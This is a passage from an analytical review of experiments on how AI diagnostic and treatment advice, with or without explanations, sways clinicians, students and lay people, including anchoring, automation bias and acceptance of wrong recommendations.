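In the pathology study, the AI's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate in 297 cases and further away in 234. Giving the AI's estimate a weight of around one half therefore looks reasonable, and 0.44 is slightly below that. Rosbach and colleagues cite 50% as the rational share for independent advice, but they interpret the 0.44 as anchoring, partly because people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice. That 30% is a poor standard for how much to use an AI's advice, because it reflects people underusing advice from other people.

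The countdown may also have made people rely more on the AI for a sensible reason. Participants working alone were less accurate when they had only 10 seconds, with an average error of 15.3 points instead of 13.6, and it makes sense to rely more on the AI when one's own estimate is worse.

The strongest evidence for anchoring in the study is that bad advice still influenced participants somewhat. They gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.30 when it was further from the truth than their own first estimate, compared with 0.74 when it was closer. But participants couldn't know which advice was bad, and anyone who uses advice will sometimes move towards a wrong answer.

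A more basic problem is that the round with the AI always came second, and no group repeated the task without it. Suppose a pathologist first says 20% for an image where the truth is 40%, then two weeks later ignores the AI's estimate of 42%, looks more carefully and says 38%. The formula gives the AI a weight of 0.82, although it had no influence. This happens because a second look and a decent AI both tend to give estimates near the truth. If a person's two readings had unrelated errors and were about as accurate as the AI's, the regression would give the AI a weight of nearly 0.5 even if nobody looked at it. People repeat many of their own errors, so the real distortion is probably smaller. The AI probably did influence these pathologists, but the study can't show by how much.

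An unaided second round would fix this problem. Researchers could also distinguish anchoring from sensible updating by showing people a number they know to be random, because any movement towards it is a mistake. In a realistic version of this test, researchers would vary the AI's accuracy, tell people what it is, and check whether the weight they give the AI follows the formula. Guo and colleagues propose a similar comparison with an ideal decision-maker, which requires knowing what each person predicted before seeing the AI's advice. Another test is to give people the same information in different orders.

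### Changing the order

Order seems to matter for AI summaries of customer reviews. *First Impressions* (2026) reports that these summaries influence people most when they are negative and when people see them before the reviews. People who had already read the reviews often did not change their opinion after seeing the summary.

This looks like anchoring on whatever comes first, but part of it may be reasonable. People who have already read the reviews learn little from a summary, so they have a reason to ignore it. The result would be clear evidence of bias if reading order affected the final opinions of people who had read both.

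*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on decision support in medical emergencies, describes earlier work in which people thought harder about an AI's output when they saw only its explanation than when they also saw a recommendation. This was true whether the recommendation came before or after their own first decision. That fits the idea that a recommended action makes people stop thinking sooner. It is weak evidence about diagnoses, though, because the experiment didn't test whether the order of diagnosis and action matters.

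None of these experiments separates the diagnosis from the action. The pathologists, online workers and review readers each made a single judgment. The mental health studies varied the cause and measured views of the treatment, but they always gave the cause first. They support the idea that people's beliefs about a cause shape what they want to do about it, but they don't show whether hearing the cause first makes it more influential.

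If an experiment did vary the order, the mechanisms should produce different results. If doctors anchor on the proposed drug, they should approve it more often when they see the drug first. If the diagnosis makes them feel that the case is solved (premature closure), they should approve more often when they see the diagnosis first. If they infer from the diagnosis that the system is competent, the order should hardly matter, because they see both the diagnosis and the drug before they decide. Equal approval in both orders could mean that order has no effect or that two effects cancel out. Recording which files the doctors open would help to distinguish these, because doctors prone to premature closure should open fewer files after seeing the diagnosis first. The competence inference needs a separate test, in which half the doctors learn that one system produced both the diagnosis and the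 proposal, and the other half learn that the two came from different systems.

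## Whether convincing explanations make people accept wrong diagnoses

The first premise is that convincing explanations make people believe a diagnosis more, even when it is wrong. Researchers have tested this premise more directly than the other two. In the usual experiment, they show some people an AI system's answers with reasons and others the answers alone, then compare the two groups on the cases where the AI is wrong.

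The group without reasons is essential, because people also follow wrong advice that comes with no argument. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the right rating 79.7% of the time with right suggestions and 19.8% with wrong ones. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. Suggestions without reasons were clearly enough to mislead them, but the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists go wrong in practice, because real screening systems make far fewer errors than 12 in 40. In another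 experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed doctors' accuracy about as much when they thought it came from a human expert as when they thought it came from an AI.

In 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations help people notice that an AI system is wrong. The explanations did not stop a biased model's errors from misleading the 457 clinicians in the study.

### What reasons add to a bare answer

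Khanna and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether reasons make wrong advice more harmful. They gave 257 medical students 15 short cases each, for 3,855 decisions in all. For each case, the student divided 100 percentage points among five drugs according to how likely each was to be the right one, then saw a recommendation from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and divided the points again. Half of the students also saw the model's reasons. The model was right 73% of the time, and the students had averaged 62% on similar questions beforehand. The paper calls the students' choices "diagnoses", but they were choosing drugs, so the results bear only indirectly on belief in a diagnosis.

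Khanna and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a student assigned to the right drug. Adding reasons to the AI's recommendation raised accuracy from 87.4% to 93.7% when the recommendation was right, and lowered it from 14.3% to 9.4% when the recommendation was wrong. The drop was larger among students whose own first choice had been right. After a wrong recommendation, their accuracy was 35.7% without reasons and 21.3% with them.

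Explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall because the AI was usually right. With effects of this size, explanations help on average whenever the AI is right more than 44% of the time. But mistakes often do more harm than right answers do good. If each point of accuracy lost mattered three times as much as each point gained, roughly as in the database case, the AI would have to be right 70% of the time for explanations to help on average, a threshold this AI barely met.

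The explanations also made students more confident in their answers when the AI was wrong. Their average confidence rose from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale where 0.2 means no preference among the five drugs and 1 means certainty.

Khanna and colleagues measured excessive trust by calculating how accurate a perfectly rational student would have to think the AI was to change their mind as much as the real students did. Suppose a student thinks a drug has a 30% chance of being the right one, and the AI recommends it. If the AI is right 73% of the time and its errors are spread evenly across the other drugs, the student should move to about 82%. A student who treats the AI as 88% accurate will move to 93%.

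When the AI was right, students treated it as 88.2% accurate if it gave reasons and 83.9% accurate if it didn't. The first figure is 15.2 points too high, but the explanations account for only 4.3 of those points. The rest was trust in the recommendation itself, and some of it may have been sensible, because an AI is probably right more often on easy questions and students can often tell which questions are easy. When the AI was wrong, students treated it as 79.2% accurate with reasons and 75.8% accurate without them.

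These figures give a rough idea of how far an explanation might move the engineer in the database case. Going from 83.9% to 88.2% means giving about 1.4 times as much weight to the AI's answer. If the explanation had the same effect on the engineer, the engineer's probability that the diagnosis is right would rise from 0.70 to 0.77, and that the restart is right from 0.59 to 0.64, still well below the approval threshold of 0.75. An average effect of this size would change the decisions of people who were already close to approving, but this engineer would not approve the restart without making some further error.

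Khanna and colleagues also conclude that explanations made students worse at telling good advice from bad, because explanations increased the shift in belief more for wrong advice than for right advice. This conclusion is less secure because students who received right advice had often favoured the right drug already, so their beliefs could not shift as far.

Showing how uncertain the AI is, a common suggestion for reducing overreliance, did not stop the AI's reasons from misleading students. Some students saw a single recommendation, and others saw the AI's top two drugs with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 6.6 points in the group that saw probabilities and by 3.1 points in the other group, where the drop was not statistically significant. Khanna and colleagues suggest that a good argument settles the doubt that the probabilities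 had raised. The probabilities still offered some protection, because students who saw them with reasons gave the right drug in 11.6% of these cases, compared with 7.3% for students who saw a single recommendation with reasons.

### Who is persuaded

Beginners often lack the knowledge that experts use to check an explanation. Xu and colleagues tested this difference in a study of skin diagnosis that *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's university department, reports that the study had nearly 800 participants, from lay people to primary care physicians. They looked at images of skin along with an AI system's prediction. Some saw only the prediction and the system's confidence in it. Others also saw similar images, a heat map marking the parts of the image that mattered most to the prediction, or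 an explanation written by a language model.

The written explanations had the largest effects on lay people in both directions. Lay people's accuracy improved by about 13% when the AI was right and fell by about 21% when it was wrong. Zewe, in the MIT article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, adds that lay people with written explanations were more confident in their wrong answers. They also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. If so, a lay person finding an explanation convincing is poor evidence that it is right, since a vague explanation is easy to write for any diagnosis and contains little that can be checked.

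Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong and gave a convincing rationale. They did best with the prediction alone, and written explanations improved their accuracy less than any other kind of explanation. They differed from lay people partly because the tasks differed. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while physicians named the skin diseases that could explain an image. People may find it easier to defer to the AI on a yes-or-no question, because its answer is already complete.

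A fairer comparison is between the physicians and medical students who did the same task. The students were noticeably more likely to defer to wrong advice, which suggests that clinical experience protects people. But according to Columbia DBMI, physicians became more deferential when they saw the AI's suggestion before forming their own view, especially if it came with a written explanation. Some of their resistance therefore seems to depend on already having a diagnosis to compare with the AI's.

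Radiologists show a similar pattern. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports an August 2026 study in which Song and colleagues had 10 readers diagnose 100 chest images with help from language models. One model worked from descriptions written by radiologists and was right in 76% of cases, while an older model worked from the images themselves and was right in 27%. The researchers scored the quality of the models' rationales and compared the scores with the readers' decisions.

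Better rationales made readers less likely to reject right suggestions and more likely to accept wrong ones. They multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion by 1.71, which would turn an acceptance rate of 40% into 53%. Expertise multiplied those odds by 0.54, which would turn 40% into 26%.

In one case, the model mistook one kind of chest tumour for another and gave a rationale that scored 4 out of 5. Four of the five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. This case shows why the odds ratio for rationales is hard to interpret. Nobody assigned good and bad rationales at random, and a model can probably argue better for a plausible wrong diagnosis than for an absurd one, so readers may have accepted some well-argued errors because the diagnoses were plausible. A better test would give different readers strong and weak arguments for the same wrong diagnosis.

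One finding by Khanna and colleagues seems to contradict the idea that expertise protects people. They divided the students by how often their first choices were right and by how sure they were of them. When the AI was wrong, explanations lowered accuracy most among students who were more often right but less sure, from 22.4% to 10.0%. Among students who were less often right but very sure, accuracy fell only from 8.6% to 4.9%. However, these weaker students had little accuracy to lose, and the stronger students still did better than them, although the explanations removed most of their advantage. All the participants were students, so the comparison is weak evidence about physicians with years of practice.

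Expertise may also affect the harms of explanations more than the benefits. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2024), 76 dermatologists were more accurate with explanations than with AI predictions alone. The gain was unrelated to experience among the 61 whose experience the researchers compared. These results combine cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so the explanations could have raised overall accuracy while making some of the AI's errors more persuasive.

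AuntMinnieEurope's *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* describes an earlier study in which researchers gave 106 radiologists and 117 internal or emergency medicine physicians advice on eight chest X-rays, sometimes with marks on the image. The non-radiologists benefited when the advice was correct. They may have had the most to gain from a mark showing where to look, but they may not have been able to tell when a mark was in the wrong place.

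### Training in AI and access to good advice

Training in AI alone may not be enough to keep physicians from accepting wrong diagnoses. Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from GPT-4o or ignore it. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in each group consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

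Independent physicians scored the quality of the reasoning without knowing which group anyone belonged to. The average score was 84.9% in the group with sound advice and 73.3% in the group with errors, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The participating physicians' top choice was right in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second. If the three cases without inserted errors were unaffected, the reasoning score on the other three must have been about 28 points lower.

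That difference may overstate how much the wrong advice misled them, because the comparison group was receiving good advice on the same cases. A physician who rejected every inserted error would still have lacked the help the other group got, and might have scored lower for that reason alone. A third group working without AI would have made it possible to separate the harm of bad advice from the absence of good advice. The trial also had no group without AI training, as Sánchez points out, so it can't show whether the training reduced the damage. And because nobody received answers without explanations, it can't show what the explanations contributed.

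Other evidence suggests that doctors don't always accept good advice from a language model. Sánchez describes a trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked on complex written cases, some with access to GPT-4. Median scores were 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 92%. If fluent explanations reliably persuaded physicians, those with access should have done much better. The trial did not establish why they gained so little. They may have asked poor questions or dismissed right answers that contradicted their first impressions.

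### Experiments that found no extra harm

In at least one experiment, radiologists who saw an AI's full reasoning were no worse at rejecting its errors. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues recruited 101 American radiologists, with an average of 13.6 years' medical experience, for *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026). Each radiologist diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and one or more scans. One group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

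The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than the group without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than the group that received the short answer. When the diagnosis and the explanation were both wrong, radiologists were no more likely to give the same wrong diagnosis as the AI with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) than with the short answer (30.6%). Spitzer and colleagues think the steps helped radiologists judge whether the diagnosis was sound.

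Radiologists did much worse with the list, giving the AI's first diagnosis 80.0% of the time when both that diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that seeing five named possibilities makes people feel that the list is complete, so they stop looking for others. That would be a form of premature closure, even though the list was meant to keep other possibilities in view.

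Both results are uncertain, partly because the groups did not face the same set of errors. The AI was wrong on only four of the 20 cases in the step-by-step format, five in the short format and seven in the list. A radiologist who independently reached the AI's wrong diagnosis also counted as following it. If the list was wrong on cases that most radiologists get wrong anyway, the 80% would overstate its influence.

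The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes paraphrased the case, so that group was not entirely without explanations. The AI was also more accurate with step-by-step reasoning (80%) than with short answers (75%). The step-by-step group still did better when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for whether the AI was right, but its advantage disappeared when they considered only cases where all the formats were right or all were wrong. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasoning, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the short answer. The trial is decent evidence that a detailed explanation need not make experienced doctors accept more errors, and weaker evidence that it makes them better at catching them.

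In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) found a small benefit from explanations outside medicine. They asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable or too high. Each person saw photographs, specifications and a verdict from GPT-5.1, which was right on 75% of the listings. Half also saw written reasons, which raised the odds of a right decision by about 16%.

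Almost all of this gain came from following good advice more often. When the AI was right, people followed it 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% with them. When it was wrong, they overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that was not statistically significant. Mishra and colleagues warn against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong, and signal detection measures support the warning. Sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 0.27 to 0.35. The criterion moved from about −0.39 to −0.49, which is also a small change but means that people became slightly readier to accept whatever the AI told them.

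The experiment showed no significant loss, but there may still have been one. The confidence interval allows for the override rate to have fallen from 40% to about 32%, or to have risen to about 44%. That range includes both no harm and harm as large as the 4.9 points that Khanna and colleagues found.

Averages over many studies can hide the same pattern. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved people's performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. That could be because explanations have no effect, or because they help when the AI is right and do equal harm when it is wrong.

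### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that some explanations are easier to check than others. A radiologist who reads that a scan shows a mass with a certain shape can look at the scan, and if the description doesn't match, that is evidence against the diagnosis. The medical students could check less. In the sample case that Khanna and colleagues print, the AI correctly repeats the patient's cholesterol and triglyceride results, then argues that a statin should come before another drug. A student can confirm every number and still not know whether the statin is the right choice, because that depends on how a doctor should weigh the results against each other. Confirming the numbers might even make the argument more convincing.

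The car buyers had a similar problem. They could look at the photographs and specifications, but the AI's reasons described how it had reached its verdict and added no new evidence about the car. Mishra and colleagues connect this with Fok and Weld's argument that explanations are most useful when people can use them to verify an answer. Sánchez similarly suggests that a radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at the marked spot, but that checking an open-ended diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as a hypothesis that nobody has tested directly.

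How easily people can check an explanation depends partly on their expertise, since a specialist may be able to check a sentence that a patient can't. The table compares the experiments on both expertise and ease of checking. The middle column is a judgment about each task, because none of the researchers measured how easy their explanations were to check.

| People and task | What they could check the reasons against | Effect of reasons when the AI was wrong |
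| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical students choosing drugs (Khanna and colleagues) | The patient's results, but with limited knowledge of how to weigh them | Probability given to the right drug fell from 14.3% to 9.4% |
| Lay people judging moles (Columbia DBMI) | The image, with little knowledge of what to look for | Accuracy fell most with written explanations, by about 21% |
| Physicians diagnosing skin disease (Columbia DBMI) | The image and their clinical experience | Accuracy held steady |
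| Radiologists diagnosing from scans (Spitzer and colleagues) | The scans and their clinical experience | Agreement with wrong diagnoses was 30.4% with full reasoning and 30.6% with a short answer |
| Car buyers judging prices (Mishra and colleagues) | Photographs and specifications, with some experience of prices | Overriding fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which was not significant |

These results fit the idea that people resist a wrong explanation when they have the evidence and knowledge to test it, but five results from different tasks can't establish this. Song and colleagues' readers are a partial exception, since they had the chest images and still accepted more wrong diagnoses when the rationales were better. In an experiment that Mishra and colleagues cite, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contained inconsistencies. This suggests that people can use the flaws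 they notice, but a polished explanation of a wrong diagnosis may have no visible flaws.

How accurate people are compared with the AI also affects whether explanations appear to help. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' trial, and GPT-4o did better than the medical students. Anything that makes people agree more often with a more accurate AI will raise their average accuracy, even if they get no better at telling when it is wrong. The same explanations could lower the accuracy of people who are better than the AI.

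Khanna and colleagues expect the problem to grow as language models improve, because better models will give more persuasive explanations for their wrong answers as well as their right ones. But better models are also wrong less often, which could outweigh the extra persuasiveness. If an AI is wrong 27% of the time, a loss of 4.9 points on each wrong answer averages out to 1.3 points per decision. If a better AI were wrong 5% of the time and its explanations did twice as much damage, the average loss would be about 0.5 points. However, the remaining errors would probably be harder to notice, and people who had seen the AI be right 19 times out of 20 would have less reason to look for them.

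## Whether clinicians who understand the case still accept the wrong treatment

In experiments, clinicians who know what is wrong with a patient sometimes follow AI advice and choose a poor treatment. None of these experiments shows that they do so because they believe a correct AI diagnosis.

### Scoring the two judgments apart

To test for carry-over, researchers need to score a clinician's judgment of the case separately from the choice of treatment. Atman, Uludag and colleagues (2026) did this with 20 radiology residents in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*. The residents read 15 fictional breast-imaging reports, which ChatGPT wrote and two radiologists checked. The cases were split evenly between benign, intermediate and malignant. For each case, the resident rated how suspicious the finding was on BI-RADS, the standard scale, and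 then chose annual screening, early follow-up, more imaging or a biopsy.

Every report included an AI estimate of cancer risk and a short interpretation of it. Each case had an accurate version and a misleading one, and their estimates differed by 33 to 80 percentage points. Each resident saw only one version of each case. The residents made 300 evaluations in total, half of them with misleading estimates.

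| Residents | Judgment | Right with accurate AI | Right with misleading AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | Category | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| All | Management | 84.0% | 67.3% |
| Early-stage | Category | 57.3% | 38.7% |
| Early-stage | Management | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Advanced | Category | 88.0% | 85.3% |
| Advanced | Management | 90.7% | 89.3% |

Across all residents, management accuracy fell by a statistically significant amount, but the fall in category accuracy was not significant. Atman and colleagues conclude that misleading estimates affect management decisions more. That may be true, but the two falls differ by only nine evaluations out of 150, and their confidence intervals overlap heavily.

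Atman and colleagues also report how often residents got only one of the two judgments right when the AI's estimates were misleading. Where residents had the category right, 19.4% still changed their management to follow the AI. Residents had the category wrong but the management right in 4.3% of evaluations.

These two figures would be the study's most useful for testing carry-over, but they don't fit its other results. With misleading estimates, residents got 93 categories and 101 management decisions right, so evaluations with the wrong category but the right management must have outnumbered the reverse by eight. The results for malignant cases alone imply at least 13 evaluations with the wrong category but the right management, or 8.7% of the 150. Residents clearly did sometimes get one judgment right and the other wrong, but the study is poor evidence that they usually got the case right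 and then chose the wrong action.

Clinicians could also commonly misjudge a case but choose the right treatment, because a resident who is unsure about a lump may rate it as less suspicious than it is and still send the patient for a biopsy to be safe. With accurate estimates, early-stage residents put only 44% of malignant cases in the right category but chose the right management for 92%. With misleading estimates, those figures fell to 16% and 48%.

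Even if the 19.4% figure were reliable, it would not demonstrate the carry-over in the heartbeat case. The misleading AI was wrong about the risk, so residents who chose the right category did so despite the AI. If they then followed the AI on management, their correct judgment of the case failed to protect them, but it wasn't why they accepted the wrong action.

Following the AI could also be reasonable in some of these cases. A resident who thinks a lump is probably benign may sensibly order a biopsy after seeing a high risk estimate, because missing a cancer is worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. That reasoning doesn't justify the errors on malignant cases, where the misleading estimates understated the risk.

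The study had no group without AI, so the falls combine the help from accurate estimates with the harm from misleading ones. The residents saw only a risk figure with an interpretation, not an explanation of what was causing the patient's problem. The difference between early-stage and advanced residents was large, but it needs confirming because the study had only 20 participants. The advanced residents, who had all completed a rotation in breast imaging, had a median confidence of 1 out of 5 in the misleading estimates, compared with 3 for early-stage residents.

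A wrong AI diagnosis can lead to wrong treatment even when the AI proposes no treatment. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, gave 259 clinicians cases of acute respiratory failure. The possible causes were pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, alone or together. An AI scored the likelihood of each cause, and the clinicians gave their own scores and chose treatments.

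On the conditions that the AI tended to get wrong, clinicians made the right treatment decision 62% of the time without AI and 50% with it. They gave more unnecessary treatments and left out more necessary ones. Their diagnoses got worse in the same way. The scoring gave each condition exactly one right treatment, so a clinician who chose the treatment that matched a wrong diagnosis made no further mistake. These results therefore support the first premise but provide little evidence about excess carry-over.

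For another group, the AI withheld the predictions likely to mislead and told clinicians to decide for themselves. Their treatment accuracy was 55%, and they left out necessary treatments in 42% of cases, compared with 31% when they worked without AI. They may have taken the lack of a prediction for a condition as a sign that the patient didn't have it.

### A known condition and a poor drug

An experiment on antidepressants is closer to the heartbeat case. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) asked 220 American clinicians, mostly psychiatrists, to choose drugs for fictional patients with major depression. The diagnosis was never in doubt. The researchers wrote drug recommendations and presented them as an AI's. Two-thirds were for a drug that a panel of five specialists considered the best choice, and the rest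 were for one that it considered poor.

One of the poor recommendations was venlafaxine for a patient with a history of heart disease caused by high blood pressure. Like diltiazem in the heartbeat case, the drug treats the diagnosed condition, here depression, but is a poor fit for the patient. Guidelines list it as a less preferred choice for people with this history.

Clinicians scored 1 for choosing a best drug, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. They averaged 0.357 without AI and 0.299 when the AI recommended a poor drug. If the clinicians who followed a poor recommendation would otherwise have scored about average, the drop means that roughly 16% of choices switched to the poor drug. Knowing the diagnosis did not prevent these errors, but most choices didn't change.

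The explanations came in four versions, and the table shows the average scores when the recommendation was poor.

| What clinicians saw with the poor recommendation | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| No explanation | 0.298 |
| A statement that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnostic codes | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history that influenced the recommendation | 0.262 |
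| Prescribing rules, including reasons to avoid a drug | 0.327 |

Only the version with four facts scored significantly below the clinicians' unaided average. It did not score significantly below the version with no explanation, so the experiment doesn't establish that the explanation itself did harm. The differences are small enough that the order of the scores could easily be chance, but that order fits the idea that people need something to check a recommendation against, since clinicians can use a prescribing rule to recognize when a drug is unsuitable.

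Clinicians rated their confidence at 3.62 out of 5 after a poor AI recommendation and 3.67 without AI, which gives no sign that the advice made them too sure of a wrong action. Everyone already accepted the diagnosis, and the explanations supported only the choice of drug, so the experiment couldn't test whether a persuasive diagnosis would have made the drug more acceptable.

Doctors were much better at rejecting extreme doses in a simulated intensive care unit. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025), 38 physicians treated a mannequin that stood in for six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The physicians first examined the patient and chose doses of fluid and of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw doses that supposedly came from an AI, with four kinds of explanation.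 The researchers asked whether they would stop a machine from giving those doses automatically.

Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. One was to sharply increase the vasopressor for a patient who had infected, leaking heart valves and whose blood pressure was already high. Physicians stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They either stopped the unsafe recommendations or asked for a senior or second opinion 92% of the time.

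These physicians let 71% of safe doses and 17% of unsafe ones go ahead, which in signal detection terms is a d′ of about 1.5. The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets had a d′ of about 0.4, so the physicians were much better at telling good advice from bad. This is good evidence that knowing the diagnosis doesn't lead doctors to accept whatever treatment comes with it.

But the unsafe doses were extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, and the physicians had already examined the patient and chosen their own doses. They already had the evidence against the AI's plan, whereas the doctor in the heartbeat case would have to find an old ultrasound report. Eye tracking of half the physicians showed that they looked at the AI's screen more when its advice was unsafe, but didn't pay more attention to the explanations or go back to the patient's chart more often. They seem to have recognised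 the danger from what they already knew, so a doctor who had not yet seen the decisive fact might have missed it.

A researcher playing the bedside nurse also tried to talk each physician out of their decision on one of the unsafe recommendations. Two junior physicians who had planned to stop the dose let it go ahead.

In an earlier experiment, explanations didn't make an AI's doses more influential (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*). The experiment had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe the same two kinds of drug for written cases. Prescriptions made with an AI suggestion differed from those made without AI by an average of 90 ml of fluid an hour, or 85 ml when the suggestion came with an explanation. The average change in vasopressor dose was the same with and without an explanation.

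The explanations listed the facts that had most influenced the suggestion, and several doctors thought the lists made little physiological sense. A more persuasive explanation might have had more effect. Nobody knows the ideal doses for these patients, so the researchers didn't score prescriptions as right or wrong, and the experiment can't show whether doctors accepted bad advice.

### Changing the plan instead of accepting it

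Clinicians can also use part of a wrong plan. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 American critical care physicians difficult sepsis cases. For each case, the physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, which five specialists had rated beforehand. The study used a real AI that had performed well on past patients overall but was weak on complex cases like these.

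Physicians who always followed the AI's single recommendation would have chosen one of the best treatments only 31.8% of the time. Physicians who saw the recommendation chose one 56.3% of the time, compared with 47.1% for physicians without AI. This difference was not statistically significant, so the poor advice did no obvious harm.

Physicians chose the AI's exact plan in 26.8% of decisions, compared with 8.0% without AI, and this increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. But when the advice was poor, they often seemed to choose a plan one step away from the AI's, such as giving the recommended fluid but changing the vasopressor. These neighbouring plans were among the best treatments far more often than plans further from the AI's. A clinician who could only approve or refuse the AI's plan could not have made such a change.

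A list of treatments to avoid didn't help. Physicians who saw such a list chose a best treatment 42.9% of the time, significantly less often than those who saw a single recommendation. When the AI wrongly listed good treatments as ones to avoid, physicians chose them in only 4.1% of decisions, compared with 15.5% without AI.

In all four of these experiments, the case established the condition. The AI never had to diagnose it, so participants could not have trusted its treatment because it had diagnosed well. Doctors who infer a good remedy from a good diagnosis, as described earlier, might do worse than these participants.

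### Learning from the results

In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether doctors notice a wrong treatment once they see that it doesn't work. They ran two experiments with physicians recruited online. Each physician saw 60 fictional patients with the same invented disease. An AI had labelled half of them highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, without giving reasons. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug had the same effect on both groups.

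In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100.

| | Patients labelled highly sensitive | Patients labelled less sensitive | Correct rating for both groups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
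| Drug works: share treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Drug works: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Drug useless: share treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Drug useless: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

On average, physicians trusted the labels throughout and thought the useless drug worked, partly because they left few untreated patients for comparison. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive.

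But a lack of evidence can't fully explain the results of the second experiment. The average physician treated 11 of the patients labelled less sensitive and left 19 untreated. Chance would usually keep the recovery rates of these two groups within 20 points of each other, yet the average rating was 47. Physicians may have mainly considered how many treated patients recovered. That would also explain why the ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were close to 70 in both experiments, since 70% of treated patients recovered each time.

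The useless drug is a case of a right diagnosis with a wrong treatment, because nobody had reason to doubt the disease. But the AI's labels predicted how patients would respond to the drug, so anyone who believed the labels already believed something about the treatment. The AI also may not have caused physicians' belief in the drug, since the experiments had no group without labels and, as Vinas and colleagues note, people often believe in useless treatments when most patients get better anyway. The labels did clearly make physicians treat one group about twice as often as the other for no good reason. In practice, doctors would also know far more about their patients than a label and an outcome.

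### Management advice from language models

Trials of language models have mostly tested whether their advice helps overall. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians watched a video of an actor describing possible heart symptoms. They answered four questions about risk, urgency and treatment, then could change their answers after seeing advice from GPT-4. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man play the patient, and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. No comparison group reconsidered the case without AI.

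The trial shows how easily a wrong treatment could go unnoticed, although nobody deliberately made the advice wrong. Only 12% of physicians initially chose the right first step, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department, while 62% chose an urgent stress test within two or three days. When the researchers put the same case to ChatGPT again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test too. That advice would have confirmed the mistake most of these physicians had already made, giving them little reason to question it.

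In *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, a larger trial from Goh's group, 92 physicians worked through five cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher and spent about two minutes longer on each case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a 2026 review. This trial also did not deliberately pair right diagnoses with wrong treatments.

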